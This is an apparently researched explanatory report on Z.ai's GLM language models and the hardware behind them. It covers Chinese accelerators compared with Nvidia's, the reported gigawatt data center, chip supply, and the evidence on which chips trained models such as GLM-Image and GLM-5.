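# Training and serving GLM models on Z.ai's Nvidia-free gigawatt compute

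## What is Z.ai, and what do training and serving a GLM model demand of chips?

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, is a Beijing company that develops the GLM series of large language models, AI systems that produce text and code. Since January 2025, US export rules have cut it off from Nvidia, the American firm whose chips most AI developers use. In July 2026, Bloomberg reported, citing one unnamed person, that Z.ai had built a one-gigawatt data center using only Chinese-made chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*. How well such chips can replace Nvidia's depends on whether they are used to train a model or to run one, because the two tasks make quite different demands on hardware.

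### The company and its models

Z.ai was founded in 2019 and grew out of research at Tsinghua University. Its official name is Knowledge Atlas Technology (SiliconANGLE, *Chinese startup Z.ai seeks $560M raise in Hong Kong IPO listing*, 2025). The company began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 and raised HK$4.17 billion at a valuation of HK$55.5 billion (about US$7.1 billion), according to Caixin Global (2026). It was losing money heavily at the time. In 2024 it had revenue of 312 million yuan and spent seven times that on research, according to the draft listing document on the Hong Kong exchange (HKEX) website.

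The GLM line began in 2021. GLM-130B followed in 2022, GLM-4.5 in July 2025 and GLM-5 in early 2026. Z.ai publishes the parameters of many of these models, the learned numbers that determine a model's behavior, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. Z.ai earned 84.5% of its 2024 revenue by installing models on customers' own infrastructure, so it has a commercial reason to support many kinds of chip. A GLM service on Chinese chips may therefore belong to a customer rather than to Z.ai.

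### What the Entity List blocks

On 16 January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Zhipu's parent company and nine related firms to its Entity List, a register of foreign organizations subject to special export restrictions. The department said these firms advance China's military modernization through AI research (Federal Register, 2025). Sellers now need a license to supply them with any item subject to the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and officials review applications with a presumption of denial. The requirement covers exports, re-exports from other countries and transfers within China. This closes Z.ai's legal route to buying Nvidia's accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks.

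The rule's entry for Zhipu's parent company has no "Footnote 4" designation, which would extend the license requirement to more foreign-made goods that depend on US technology. Some accounts overstate the restriction. Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI*, for example, described the entry as having this designation.

Zhipu objected to the listing and said it would not materially affect its business because it had its own core technology. Its later prospectus goes further, stating that the company relied on no EAR item at all between 2022 and mid-2025. But this does not show which chips trained or ran its models in those years, because a company can rent computing time without buying the chips, and the prospectus lists dependence on outside suppliers of computing as a major risk.

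### Training and serving

Training sets a model's parameters. Z.ai and Tsinghua researchers describe the stages for their 2026 flagship in *GLM-5* (2026). Pre-training and a further stage for long documents together covered 28.5 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Post-training then began with fine-tuning on examples, followed by several rounds of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens behavior that scores well.

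Pre-training runs as a single job across a cluster of networked accelerators. Each accelerator handles a slice of the data or of the model, and the chips must repeatedly exchange results because each parameter update depends on all of them. One slow chip delays the rest, and a failed chip can halt the run. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI and computing trends, notes that frontier training takes tens of thousands of chips. At that scale, communication takes up more of the time, and arithmetic units sit idle waiting for data.

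Serving, also called inference, means running the finished model to answer requests. Because the requests are independent, an operator can load a copy of the model onto each of several groups of chips and divide the traffic among them, and a fault in one group need not disturb the others. Each group can still be large. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of 671 billion parameters, in which part of the work was spread across 160 Huawei accelerators (320 silicon dies). Connecting that many chips requires a demanding network, but a far smaller one than a 10,000-chip training run needs.

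Serving accounts for a substantial share of the computation. Z.ai reported average consumption of 4.2 trillion tokens a day in November 2025. If a model the size of GLM-4.5 had processed all of them, then in less than four weeks serving would have used as much computation as the entire pre-training of GLM-5. The actual amount was probably lower, because smaller models handled some of the traffic and reusing stored results avoided some of the work.

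Reinforcement learning is a form of training that includes the same kind of work as serving, because the model must generate many attempts before it can learn from them. Z.ai's system for GLM-5 separates this generation from parameter updates. In principle, a developer could run the two on different chips, so a statement that a model "was trained on" a given chip leaves unclear which stage ran on it.

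### Mixture of experts

GLM-5 is a mixture-of-experts model. A conventional "dense" network uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts network replaces part of most layers with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. GLM-5 has 256 experts and 744 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for any one token. GLM-4.5 had 355 billion parameters with 32 billion active, so Z.ai roughly doubled the model's total size while increasing the active part by a quarter.

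The amount of arithmetic depends mainly on the number of active parameters. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter for each training token, which comes to about 7 × 10²⁴ operations for GLM-5. A single Huawei Ascend 910C accelerator would need about 280 years to perform them at its full rated speed.

The memory needed depends on the total number of parameters, because the router may send a token to any expert. At 8 bits per parameter, GLM-5 takes up 744 gigabytes. A 910C has 128 gigabytes, so the parameters alone require six chips, or twelve at 16 bits. When the experts are on different chips, tokens have to be sent over the network to reach them, and the results sent back. Z.ai reduced GLM-5 to 80 layers to limit this traffic.

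### Memory, prefill and decode

Chips need enough memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from memory to the arithmetic units, as well as enough capacity. Leading accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies placed beside the processor and connected to it by thousands of fine wires. HBM is hard to make, and Epoch AI regards its short supply as the main near-term limit on Huawei's production.

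A language model answers a prompt in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt. It can work on thousands of tokens at once, so a chip uses each parameter it fetches from memory many times, and arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill runs. During decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time, and the chips must read the active parameters again for every token.

Decode spends far more time reading parameters than doing arithmetic, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose GLM-5 served a single user with 8-bit parameters. Each new token would require reading 40 gigabytes, which would take 12.5 milliseconds at the 910C's bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes per second. The arithmetic would take about 0.05 milliseconds. (The model does not fit on one chip, but spreading it over several shortens both times.) Operators therefore process many users' tokens together, so that they can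 read a parameter once and use it for several users. This works less well with a mixture of experts than with a dense model, because different tokens use different experts.

Memory also limits how many users can share a batch. In the attention step, a model relates each token to the ones before it. To avoid recomputing intermediate results for those earlier tokens, the system stores them in the KV ("key-value") cache, which grows with the length of the text and the number of users. GLM-5 uses a compressed cache with 576 numbers per token in each layer, while the more common method Z.ai tested against it uses 2,048. At 16 bits per number and 80 layers, a conversation of 200,000 tokens takes about 18 gigabytes with the compressed cache and about 66 gigabytes with the more common method.

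Huawei has designed its newest chips around the two phases. Eric Xu presented two versions of the Ascend 950 in his speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025). The 950PR has cheaper, slower memory and is meant for prefill. The 950DT has faster memory and is meant for decode and training, which both need high bandwidth to memory and between chips.

### Kernels and CUDA

A chip's rated speed is of little use without software that can reach it. Much of that software consists of kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on an accelerator, such as multiplying two matrices or sending tokens to their experts. The best way to write a kernel depends on details of the hardware. For example, the Ascend 950 can fetch data from memory in blocks of 128 bytes, while the previous generation used 512, so the same calculation may need to be arranged differently on each.

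CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing and running such programs, and developers wrote most AI software for it first. Huawei's counterpart is CANN. To run a CUDA kernel on Huawei's Ascend chips, developers have to translate or rewrite it and then tune it. Epoch AI judges CANN far less mature than CUDA and expects Huawei's chips to lag Nvidia's by more in practice than their specifications suggest.

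A model's architecture can reflect a particular chip. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, chose the number of parallel attention units ("heads") in its V3 model to suit Nvidia's H800. Z.ai considered that number wrong for other hardware. It gave GLM-5 a third fewer heads and made each one larger, which reduces the arithmetic in decode without changing the amount in training.

China has several accelerator makers, and each maker's chips need their own software work. *GLM-5* lists seven platforms to which Z.ai had adapted the model: Huawei Ascend, Moore Threads, Hygon, Cambricon, Kunlunxin, MetaX and Enflame. The paper describes the adaptation as work on kernels and inference frameworks, so the list is evidence that GLM-5 can run on these platforms but doesn't show where Z.ai trained it.

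### The chips compared

Huawei is the leading Chinese chip designer and the one with the most public data. The table compares its recent accelerators with Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, and two newer Nvidia chips. Speeds are theoretical peaks in petaflops (PFLOPS), or 10¹⁵ operations per second. FP16, FP8 and FP4 are number formats of 16, 8 and 4 bits, and INT8 is an 8-bit format for whole numbers. Chips handle shorter formats faster, so speeds are comparable only within the same format.

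| Chip | Peak speed (PFLOPS) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | about 0.4 FP16 | about 64 GB | about 1.6 TB/s | – |
| Ascend 910C | about 0.8 FP16; 1.5 INT8 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | about 600 W |
| Ascend 950PR | 1 FP8; 2 FP4 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 600 W (as a card) |
| Ascend 950DT | 1 FP8; 2 FP4 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | – |
| Nvidia H100 | about 1 FP16; 2 FP8 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 700 W |
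| Nvidia B300 | 13.5 FP4 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | – |
| Nvidia Rubin | about 35 FP4 | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | about 2,000 W |

These numbers vary in reliability. Those for the 950 series are Huawei's own, and the 910C's memory figures come from Tom's Hardware. The 910B row halves the 910C's figures because the 910C joins two 910Bs in one package, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025), which also put the 910C at roughly 80% of an H100. The INT8 speed is calculated from the throughput and efficiency that Zuo and colleagues measured. The power figures for the 910C and Rubin are the least reliable, since they come from the essay *What GLM-5.3 Flash running on Chinese hardware actually means*, which warns readers not to rely on the exact numbers.

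On paper, a B300 does 6.75 times as much FP4 arithmetic as either version of the 950 but has only twice the memory bandwidth of the 950DT, so the gap is much narrower for decode than for prefill. Compared with the older 910C, the 950 adds support for FP8 and FP4, and its connections to other chips are 2.5 times as fast. Its peak in 8-bit arithmetic is lower, at 1 PFLOPS against 1.5, although the 910C reaches its figure only with integers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei shrank each of the two processor dies from about 665 to 400 square millimeters, probably to get more working chips out of each wafer.

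"Chip" also means different things in different reports. A die is a single piece of silicon, a chip is usually the finished package, and a card is a circuit board that carries one or more packages. A 910C contains two processor dies, so Huawei's 384-chip CloudMatrix system contains 768 dies, and a "10,000-chip" cluster would hold only 5,000 910Cs if the writer had counted dies. A card's specifications can also differ from those of the chip it carries. According to TrendForce, the Atlas 350, a card built on the 950PR, has 112 gigabytes of memory and 1.4 terabytes per second of bandwidth, both below the figures Huawei announced for the chip.

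Dividing a data center's total power by the wattage of one chip gives too high a chip count. The 600 watts for a 910C cover only the accelerator. Power also goes to the CloudMatrix system's 192 general-purpose processors and large network, and to cooling the building.

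## What has been reported about the gigawatt site, and how many chips could it hold?

Nearly all public information about the gigawatt site comes from one Bloomberg article of 20 July 2026, whose details come from one unnamed person. At full capacity, the site would hold roughly half a million Huawei accelerators. Huawei shipped about 650,000 of its best chip in 2025, so the site was probably running at a small fraction of its capacity when the article appeared.

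### What Bloomberg reported

A close Chinese retelling of the article is 凤凰网科技's *消息称智谱建成大型AI数据中心* (2026), from the technology desk of the news portal Phoenix. It attributes five points to Bloomberg and its source:

- Z.ai has finished building a data center with a capacity of one gigawatt.
- All of the site's chips are Chinese-made.
- Z.ai has begun to operate part of the site.
- The site is meant to help the company develop its most advanced GLM models.
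- Z.ai has now "built or operates" several computing clusters, each with more than 10,000 chips.

Bloomberg's source did not name the chip supplier or give the site's location, cost or construction timetable, as Tom's Hardware noted. Accounts of Bloomberg's article also do not give the number of chips installed or the power the site was drawing. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment and has not confirmed the details, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese AI lab just built a giant data centre*.

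A data center can be "complete" but only partly in operation, because builders finish the halls, power supply and cooling before operators install the servers, which sometimes takes years. Tom's Hardware wrote of this site that China can build a one-gigawatt shell much faster than it can produce the chips to fill it.

The chip supplier can only be inferred. Tom's Hardware pointed to Huawei because Z.ai had reportedly trained a recent model on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei is by far the largest Chinese maker. But Z.ai had adapted GLM-5 to seven Chinese platforms by early 2026, and one site can hold chips from several makers.

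### The other reports of 21 July

Several Chinese outlets carried the news the next day without crediting Bloomberg, but their wording is so similar that they may not be independent confirmation. *盘中涨超20%！智谱落地1GW级国产AI算力数据中心，完成收购中科加禾* (澎湃新闻, 2026) and *智谱收购中科加禾，并落地1GW级国产AI算力数据中心* (罗, 2026) both present the news as something their reporters had "learned" and describe the site in almost the same sentence.

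Two other versions share a longer passage that describes the site as supplying the computing power needed for large-scale model training. 证券时报's *智谱1GW算力、顶尖Infra相继落子 下一代布局渐明* attributed this statement to analysts. 钛媒体's *智谱AI落地1GW国产算力中心，同步完成对中科加禾的收购*, published thirteen minutes later, attributed it to people familiar with the matter.

All four articles mention both the data center and Z.ai's purchase of XCore Sigma, a chip-software company. Phoenix's retelling of the Bloomberg article doesn't mention the purchase, so the four outlets seem to have worked from a common text other than Bloomberg's article. That text most likely came from someone at or close to Z.ai. If so, it gives some support to the claim that the site exists, but doesn't independently confirm it. The verb in these articles, 落地 (roughly "to put into effect"), is also looser than "completed".

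*Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre* (Chang, 2026), in the South China Morning Post, cites "people familiar with the matter", who may or may not include Bloomberg's source. The stock had lost more than 40% over the previous week and regained much of that in a day on the news.

### Training, serving and the 10,000-chip clusters

Outlets disagree about the site's purpose. According to the Phoenix retelling, it is for developing GLM. Tom's Hardware and The Next Web both wrote of training, and the web address of Bloomberg's original article, linked in ServerNews' *Z.AI построила гигантский ИИ ЦОД исключительно на китайских ускорителях* (2026), ends in "to train AI". Chang wrote that Z.ai would use the site "to train and deploy" its models. 中财网's *Z.AI建成1吉瓦数据中心仅用国产芯片 股价涨37%* (2026), a short unsourced item, gives the purpose as "develop and deploy".

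The evidence is therefore stronger for training than for serving, though an operator could also serve users on the same hardware. The site's purpose affects which chips would suit it, because some of Huawei's newest accelerators have memory too slow to make them a good choice for training. All of these descriptions are of plans, and none of the articles names a GLM model that has run there.

It is also unclear whether the 10,000-chip clusters are at the site. The Phoenix retelling mentions them in the same paragraph as the data center's partial operation and begins the next paragraph with "at this scale", which could mean that they are part of the site. TechNode wrote that Z.ai "also operates" them, which suggests that they are elsewhere. The phrase "built or operates" fits a mixture, with some clusters at the new site and others in rented space.

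It is also uncertain whether the clusters' chips are Chinese. The Phoenix retelling describes the data center as using only Chinese chips but gives no origin for the chips in the clusters. The Next Web wrote that none of the clusters' chips were Nvidia's, and Tom's Hardware put "zero Nvidia silicon" in its headline. Both outlets may be reflecting the original article, or they may be applying to every cluster what Bloomberg's source said only about the site.

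Only 中财网 gives a number for the site itself, reporting at least 10,000 Chinese chips installed so far. The item cites no source and otherwise follows Bloomberg's article, so the number could well be a garbled version of the sentence about clusters.

### Who owns it and who paid

As of early December 2026, the site's location, chip supplier and owner still appear to be unpublished. TechNode's *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (2026) reports that Z.ai raised about US$5 billion in September from shares and convertible bonds, partly for computing resources and for adapting its software to domestic chips. The financing announcement does not identify a site, supplier or owner.

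Z.ai's finances make it doubtful that the company bought a gigawatt of hardware itself. VNET, a data-center operator, has filled a comparable campus in Inner Mongolia with Huawei chips, possibly for ByteDance. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates from satellite images and other evidence that the campus cost about $8.4 billion for 221 megawatts of computing equipment, or $38 million per megawatt. At that rate, a gigawatt site would cost between $25 billion and $38 billion, depending on whether the gigawatt includes cooling.

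By the time of Bloomberg's article, Z.ai had raised about $4.5 billion on the stock market, most of it from a HK$31.4 billion share placement in July (李, 2026, *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%*). If Z.ai had spent the full $4.5 billion on the site, it could have paid for roughly 120 megawatts. The September financing would have roughly doubled that capacity.

Another company may own the buildings, the chips or both. Z.ai does pay others for computing. Its cost of sales rose more than sevenfold in the first half of 2026, to 702 million yuan (about $100 million), and 李 attributed the increase mainly to computing service fees. Those accounts end on 30 June, so they don't rule out a large purchase in July.

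The timing also suggests that Z.ai has a partner. The largest AI data centers take a little under two years to go from empty land to operation, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and VNET's campus opened its first building about 15 months after land clearing began. Work on Z.ai's site therefore probably began before the company listed in January 2026, at a time when it had far less money than a project of this size requires. The evidence does not establish The Next Web's claim that Z.ai is "betting on owning the hardware".

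### How many chips a gigawatt can power

A gigawatt could power at most 1.7 million Ascend 910C chips at 600 watts each, but that would leave no power for the rest of the equipment.

The VNET campus allows a better estimate. Epoch AI puts its computing capacity at 123,000 "H100-equivalents", a unit that measures peak speed relative to one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's production figures imply that it counts each 910C as 0.79 of an H100, so the campus would contain about 156,000 910Cs. Dividing 221 megawatts by that number gives 1.4 kilowatts per chip, more than twice what the chip uses alone.

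The 221 megawatts are "IT power", which covers servers and networking but not cooling. Across the sites that Epoch AI tracks, cooling and other overheads add 20% to 50%. That brings the total to between 1.7 and 2.1 kilowatts per 910C.

Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT needs more power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* covers Huawei's own campus in Inner Mongolia, where a building under construction reportedly has room for 100,000 accelerators. Epoch AI assumes Huawei will fill 76% of that space, the reported rack occupancy in the surrounding district, and that the building will add 135 megawatts. This works out to 1.8 kilowatts per 950DT before cooling.

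| What the power figure covers | Power per chip | Chips in one gigawatt | Power for 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910C, accelerator only | 0.6 kW | 1,700,000 | 6 MW |
| 910C, with servers and network | 1.4 kW | 700,000 | 14 MW |
| 910C, with cooling as well | 1.7–2.1 kW | 470,000–590,000 | 17–21 MW |
| 950DT, with servers and network | 1.8 kW | 560,000 | 18 MW |
| 950DT, with cooling as well | 2.1–2.7 kW | 375,000–470,000 | 21–27 MW |

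Bloomberg's source did not specify whether "one gigawatt" means IT power or whole-site power. The rows with cooling apply if it means whole-site power, and the rows without cooling apply if it means IT power. Epoch AI models power from cooling equipment seen in satellite images and from the chips' known efficiency, so the per-chip figures are estimates. They apply only to Huawei's chips.

Under any of these assumptions, one cluster of 10,000 chips would take up about 2% of the site, or nearly 3% at most. Filling the site with 910Cs would take about 50 such clusters.

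AI data centers typically draw 60% to 80% of their capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, even a full one-gigawatt site would average 600 to 800 megawatts.

On paper, a gigawatt of 910C equipment matches about 560,000 H100s in peak speed. The largest AI data center that Epoch AI lists, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.475 million H100-equivalents on 1,246 megawatts. For the same IT power, a site full of 910Cs would have a little under half of Colossus 2's peak speed.

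### The supply of chips

Tom's Hardware estimates that Huawei made 812,000 AI chips in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates about 800,000. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates 805,000, up from 507,000 Ascend chips of all kinds in 2024, and counts 653,000 of the 2025 chips as 910Cs. Filling the gigawatt site with 910Cs would therefore have taken 72% to 90% of that chip's 2025 output, even if the gigawatt includes power for cooling.

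Other buyers were competing for the same chips. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, the VNET campus alone holds nearly a quarter as many 910Cs as Huawei shipped that year, which would leave about 500,000 for all of Huawei's other customers, including its own cloud business.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, about as many as the company reportedly expects to ship. The total has nearly doubled, but half of the chips are of a type poorly suited to training.

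| Chip | Estimated output, 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower memory, not HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | Chinese HBM for 240,000 chips, smuggled HBM for 80,000 |

The 950PR went into mass production early in the year and was available before Bloomberg's article. Huawei designed it for prefill, so 950PRs could make up a good part of the site's chips if Z.ai uses the site partly to deploy its models, as Chang reported. They would be a poor choice for a site devoted to training.

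The 950DT is the better training chip, but Huawei scheduled it for the last quarter of 2026, so it cannot account for the part of the site already running in July. Even the chip's full output for the year would not fill the site.

### Factories and memory

Huawei designs its accelerators but relies on other companies to make them. For the 910C, it used many processor dies from TSMC in Taiwan. According to Epoch AI, Huawei got around US export controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through a front company. For the 950 series, Huawei depends much more on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker.

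SMIC has little spare capacity. Tom's Hardware reported that its most advanced stable production process is running at more than 93% of capacity. Many Ascend dies fail because they are large, and a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. According to SemiAnalysis, SMIC has therefore given Ascend chips a fairly small share of its capacity, since small phone processors make better business sense. It adds that SMIC could quickly shift capacity from phone processors to Ascend dies if Huawei or the government wanted it to.

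HBM is harder to replace. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks before US controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI assumes 80% went to Huawei. A 910C needs eight stacks, so after packaging losses Huawei's share would be enough for about a million chips. Huawei used much of that share in 2025, and Epoch AI expects the rest to run out in 2026.

After that, Huawei must rely on smuggled HBM and on two Chinese makers, CXMT and the much smaller XMC. CXMT began the year able to start only about 5,000 HBM wafers a month. Epoch AI, using SemiAnalysis's data, expects that number to reach 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. The Chinese HBM available to Huawei in 2026 is enough for the 240,000 950DTs in the table. With cooling, those chips would use 510 to 640 megawatts, so a full year's supply would not fill this one site.

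Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative, and the real number of 950DTs could be well above or below 320,000. Chips from other makers would help only a little. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese AI computing output, and rivals such as Cambricon, Baidu and Alibaba need HBM from the same sources.

Demand is also growing. According to Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026), DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia. That number is half of Epoch AI's estimate for the chip's 2026 output. Beijing is also drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centers over five years, with at least 80% of the technology coming from Chinese suppliers.

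DeepSeek's project also shows that a headline power figure can be a poor guide to the number of chips. The 160,000 accelerators are apparently for the one-gigawatt site described in *DeepSeek Plans 1GW Data Center in Inner Mongolia, China* (Oladimeji, 2026), but they would use only 340 to 430 megawatts. Channel Insider wrote in September that this could become one of the largest known clusters of Huawei accelerators. A full Z.ai site would be about three times as large, and it would be odd for the press to overlook it only seven weeks after reporting that it existed.

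### How full the site could be

As a low estimate, Bloomberg's "several" clusters would use 50 to 110 megawatts, or 5% to 11% of a gigawatt, if there are three to five of them, each has slightly more than 10,000 910Cs, and all are at the site. The share is smaller if some are elsewhere, and larger if "more than 10,000" means 20,000 or 30,000 chips per cluster.

For a high estimate, suppose that Z.ai or its partner obtained 156,000 910Cs, the number Epoch AI attributes to the VNET campus. That would have been exceptionally many for a company of Z.ai's size, since ByteDance, the campus's possible user, is far larger. The chips would use between 270 and 330 megawatts.

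The site was therefore probably between 5% and 33% full in July 2026, and the lower part of that range is more likely because Z.ai has limited money. Epoch AI estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment, so a satellite image could narrow the range considerably, but only if the site's location were known. Z.ai is unlikely to fill the site before 2027 unless it relies heavily on 950PRs, which would make the site more useful for serving GLM than for training it.

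## Which GLM models were trained on Chinese chips, and was any trained at this site?

The clearest case of a GLM model trained on Chinese chips is GLM-Image, a small image generator from January 2026. Z.ai announced that it had trained the model on Huawei's Ascend accelerators. Some websites make the same claim about two far larger language models, but it is probably false for GLM-5 and unconfirmed for GLM-5.2. As of early December 2026, no public report appears to name a model that Z.ai trained at the gigawatt site. Going by the dates, Z.ai could have used the site for some of the work on models released from August onward, and on GLM-5.5, which it had not released by late November.

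| Model | Release | Parameters | Reported training hardware | Could it have used the site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Image | 14 January 2026 | 16 billion | Ascend, according to Z.ai | No |
| GLM-5 | 11 February 2026 | 744 billion | Ascend, according to several websites but not Z.ai | Almost certainly not |
| GLM-5.1 | between February and June 2026 | 744 billion | None known | Very unlikely |
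| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | probably about 750 billion | "Purportedly" Ascend | Only if the site opened well before July |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | same base as GLM-5.2 | None known | Yes, for post-training |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | August 2026 | – | None known | Possibly, but time was short |
| GLM-5.4 | 23 November 2026 | about 750 billion | None known | Yes, for post-training |
| GLM-5.5 | planned | about 3 trillion | None known | Yes |

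The last column depends on Bloomberg's report of 20 July that Z.ai had begun operating part of the site. Bloomberg's source gave no starting date, so the first chips could have been running for weeks by then.

The size of GLM-5.4 comes from a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which describes the model as built on an existing one with 750 billion parameters. That model almost certainly belongs to the GLM-5 line, because one chapter of Z.ai's technical report rounds GLM-5's 744 billion parameters to 750 billion. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which came between GLM-5 and GLM-5.4, are probably the same size.

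### GLM-Image

Z.ai called GLM-Image the first state-of-the-art Chinese multimodal model (one that handles both text and images) to complete its training on domestic chips, according to Invezz's *China's Zhipu trains AI image model on Huawei Ascend chips amid sanctions* (2026). The company said it used Huawei's Atlas 800T A2, a server built around the Ascend 910B chip, and MindSpore, Huawei's software framework for building and training neural networks. Most developers outside Huawei use PyTorch instead of MindSpore.

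This is good evidence that Z.ai can train a model on Ascend, but the model is small. According to its model card, GLM-Image has a 9-billion-parameter part that plans the image and a 7-billion-parameter part that draws it. GLM-5 is more than 46 times as large. The planning part also started out as GLM-4-9B, an older text model, and Z.ai's announcement doesn't cover which chips trained that model.

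*Refining Words in Pictures* points out that Z.ai did not disclose how many chips it used or how much processing the training took, so the run can't show how efficient the chips were. The hardest problems of large training runs appear only on clusters of 10,000 chips, which a model of this size does not need.

The South China Morning Post's report on the announcement cited a person familiar with the matter, who said it was not yet known how well Ascend chips could train flagship models such as GLM-5. GLM-5 came out four weeks later, and its pre-training must have finished some time before that. If this person was well informed, Z.ai had probably pre-trained GLM-5 on other chips.

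### How the claim about GLM-5 spread

On the day Z.ai released GLM-5, Reuters summarized the company's press release, writing that Z.ai had developed the model "using domestically manufactured chips for inference" and naming Huawei Ascend, Moore Threads, Cambricon and Kunlunxin. The wording is confusing because developing a model also requires training, and some readers concluded that Z.ai had used these chips for training. The list of makers is evidence against that reading. The chips in a training run have to work in step, so splitting one run across four makers' chips would be very difficult and bring little benefit. Running a finished model on all four is much easier.

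Other websites made stronger claims. Intelligibberish, a technology blog, wrote on 22 February that Z.ai had trained the entire model with MindSpore on 100,000 Ascend 910Bs. Six days earlier, Machine Herald (2026), a news site whose byline names an AI model, had published the claim without the number of chips. It credited two other websites, WinBuzzer and Digital Applied, and said the claim still needed independent confirmation.

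Digital Applied's *GLM-5 Released* (2026) is a poor source for the claim that GLM-5 was trained on Ascend chips. It states that Z.ai had announced Ascend training for GLM-Image but had made no equivalent claim for GLM-5, yet a later passage calls GLM-5 proof that frontier training doesn't require Nvidia hardware. Perhaps an early version contained the Ascend claim and Digital Applied corrected only part of the text.

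An unofficial website about GLM-5 may be closer to the origin of the claim. It states several times that Z.ai trained the model on Ascend with MindSpore, and it shares whole phrases with Digital Applied's article, so one was probably copied from the other, or both from a third page. The site's writer evidently worked without Z.ai's technical documents, since they still expected Z.ai to publish the model's parameters and listed 44 billion active parameters instead of 40 billion.

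A post on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, attributed the MindSpore claim to Reuters. But the Reuters story of 11 February does not mention MindSpore and connects GLM-5 with Ascend only for inference.

Z.ai had named Ascend and MindSpore for GLM-Image in January, and someone probably attributed both to GLM-5 by mistake.

The figure of 100,000 chips is doubtful for other reasons too. At 30% of their peak speed, that many chips would have finished the computation for GLM-5's pre-training in about a week, so Z.ai would hardly have needed so many. The total would also have equaled about a fifth of Huawei's Ascend output in 2024. At the VNET campus's cost per megawatt, a cluster of that size would have cost roughly $2.7 billion, about five times what Z.ai raised when it went public in January 2026. Z.ai could in principle have rented the cluster, but it would have been among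 the largest in China.

### Evidence in the GLM-5 technical report

Z.ai's documents describe Chinese chips as hardware for running GLM-5. The GLM-5 model card mentions Ascend under deployment, and Z.ai described the model as "highly compatible" with seven Chinese chip brands, according to DIGITIMES. The chapter on Chinese chips in the technical report, *GLM-5*, covers only serving. Its passages on training infrastructure do not name any chip.

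Other details in the technical report suggest that Z.ai used Nvidia chips for at least part of the post-training. The best evidence is that GLM-5 generated its attempts during reinforcement learning in a number format called FP8. Nvidia's H100 supports FP8, but Huawei's chips lacked it until the Ascend 950 series, which came too late for GLM-5. When Z.ai's engineers adapted the model to Ascend for serving, they used 8-bit and 4-bit whole numbers instead.

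This evidence isn't conclusive. A chip without FP8 arithmetic can still store parameters in FP8 and convert them before use, which saves memory and some time. Some other Chinese chips may support FP8, so the argument applies more to Ascend than to Chinese chips in general.

A second piece of evidence is a problem with a CUDA kernel. GLM-5 uses sparse attention, in which a small component called an indexer picks the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens and the model ignores the rest. SGLang, an open-source engine for serving language models, had a fast CUDA kernel for this "top-k" selection, but it could return different selections for the same input. Z.ai's researchers found that such kernels ruined reinforcement learning after a few steps, so they switched to torch.topk, a slower PyTorch function that always returns the same selection for the same input.

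To see a CUDA kernel fail in this way, the researchers must have run it on hardware that executes CUDA code, which Ascend chips don't. Some Chinese makers design their chips to accept CUDA programs with few changes, but Nvidia's chips are the obvious candidate. The passage suggests that Z.ai ran reinforcement-learning experiments on Nvidia hardware. It doesn't show which chips the final run used, since torch.topk is a general PyTorch function and PyTorch also works on Ascend through an adapter.

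Z.ai's researchers write that they used torch.topk in their training engine throughout reinforcement learning, so that engine ran on PyTorch. The claim that GLM-5 was "trained entirely with MindSpore" therefore cannot be right, whatever chips were used.

The technical report often uses the word "GPU", which usually refers to Nvidia's or AMD's chips. But the report also refers to "Chinese GPU ecosystems" and includes Ascend among them, so the word is weaker evidence of Nvidia or AMD hardware than it seems.

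Z.ai also designed GLM-5 with Chinese chips in mind, which is some evidence that it was trained on Ascend. Z.ai's researchers state that they adapted the model to Chinese chips "from the first day", and they rejected DeepSeek's number of attention heads because it suited Nvidia's H800. During fine-tuning, they also trained the model to tolerate 4-bit parameters, the format that later allowed it to fit on a single Ascend server. But these choices all make the model easier to serve, and a developer could make all of them while training on Nvidia hardware.

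Z.ai's silence is harder to interpret. The company publicized its use of Ascend chips for GLM-Image, so one would expect it to announce training a model 46 times as large on them, which would have been a much bigger achievement. But a company on the US Entity List may prefer not to discuss its hardware, whichever country it comes from.

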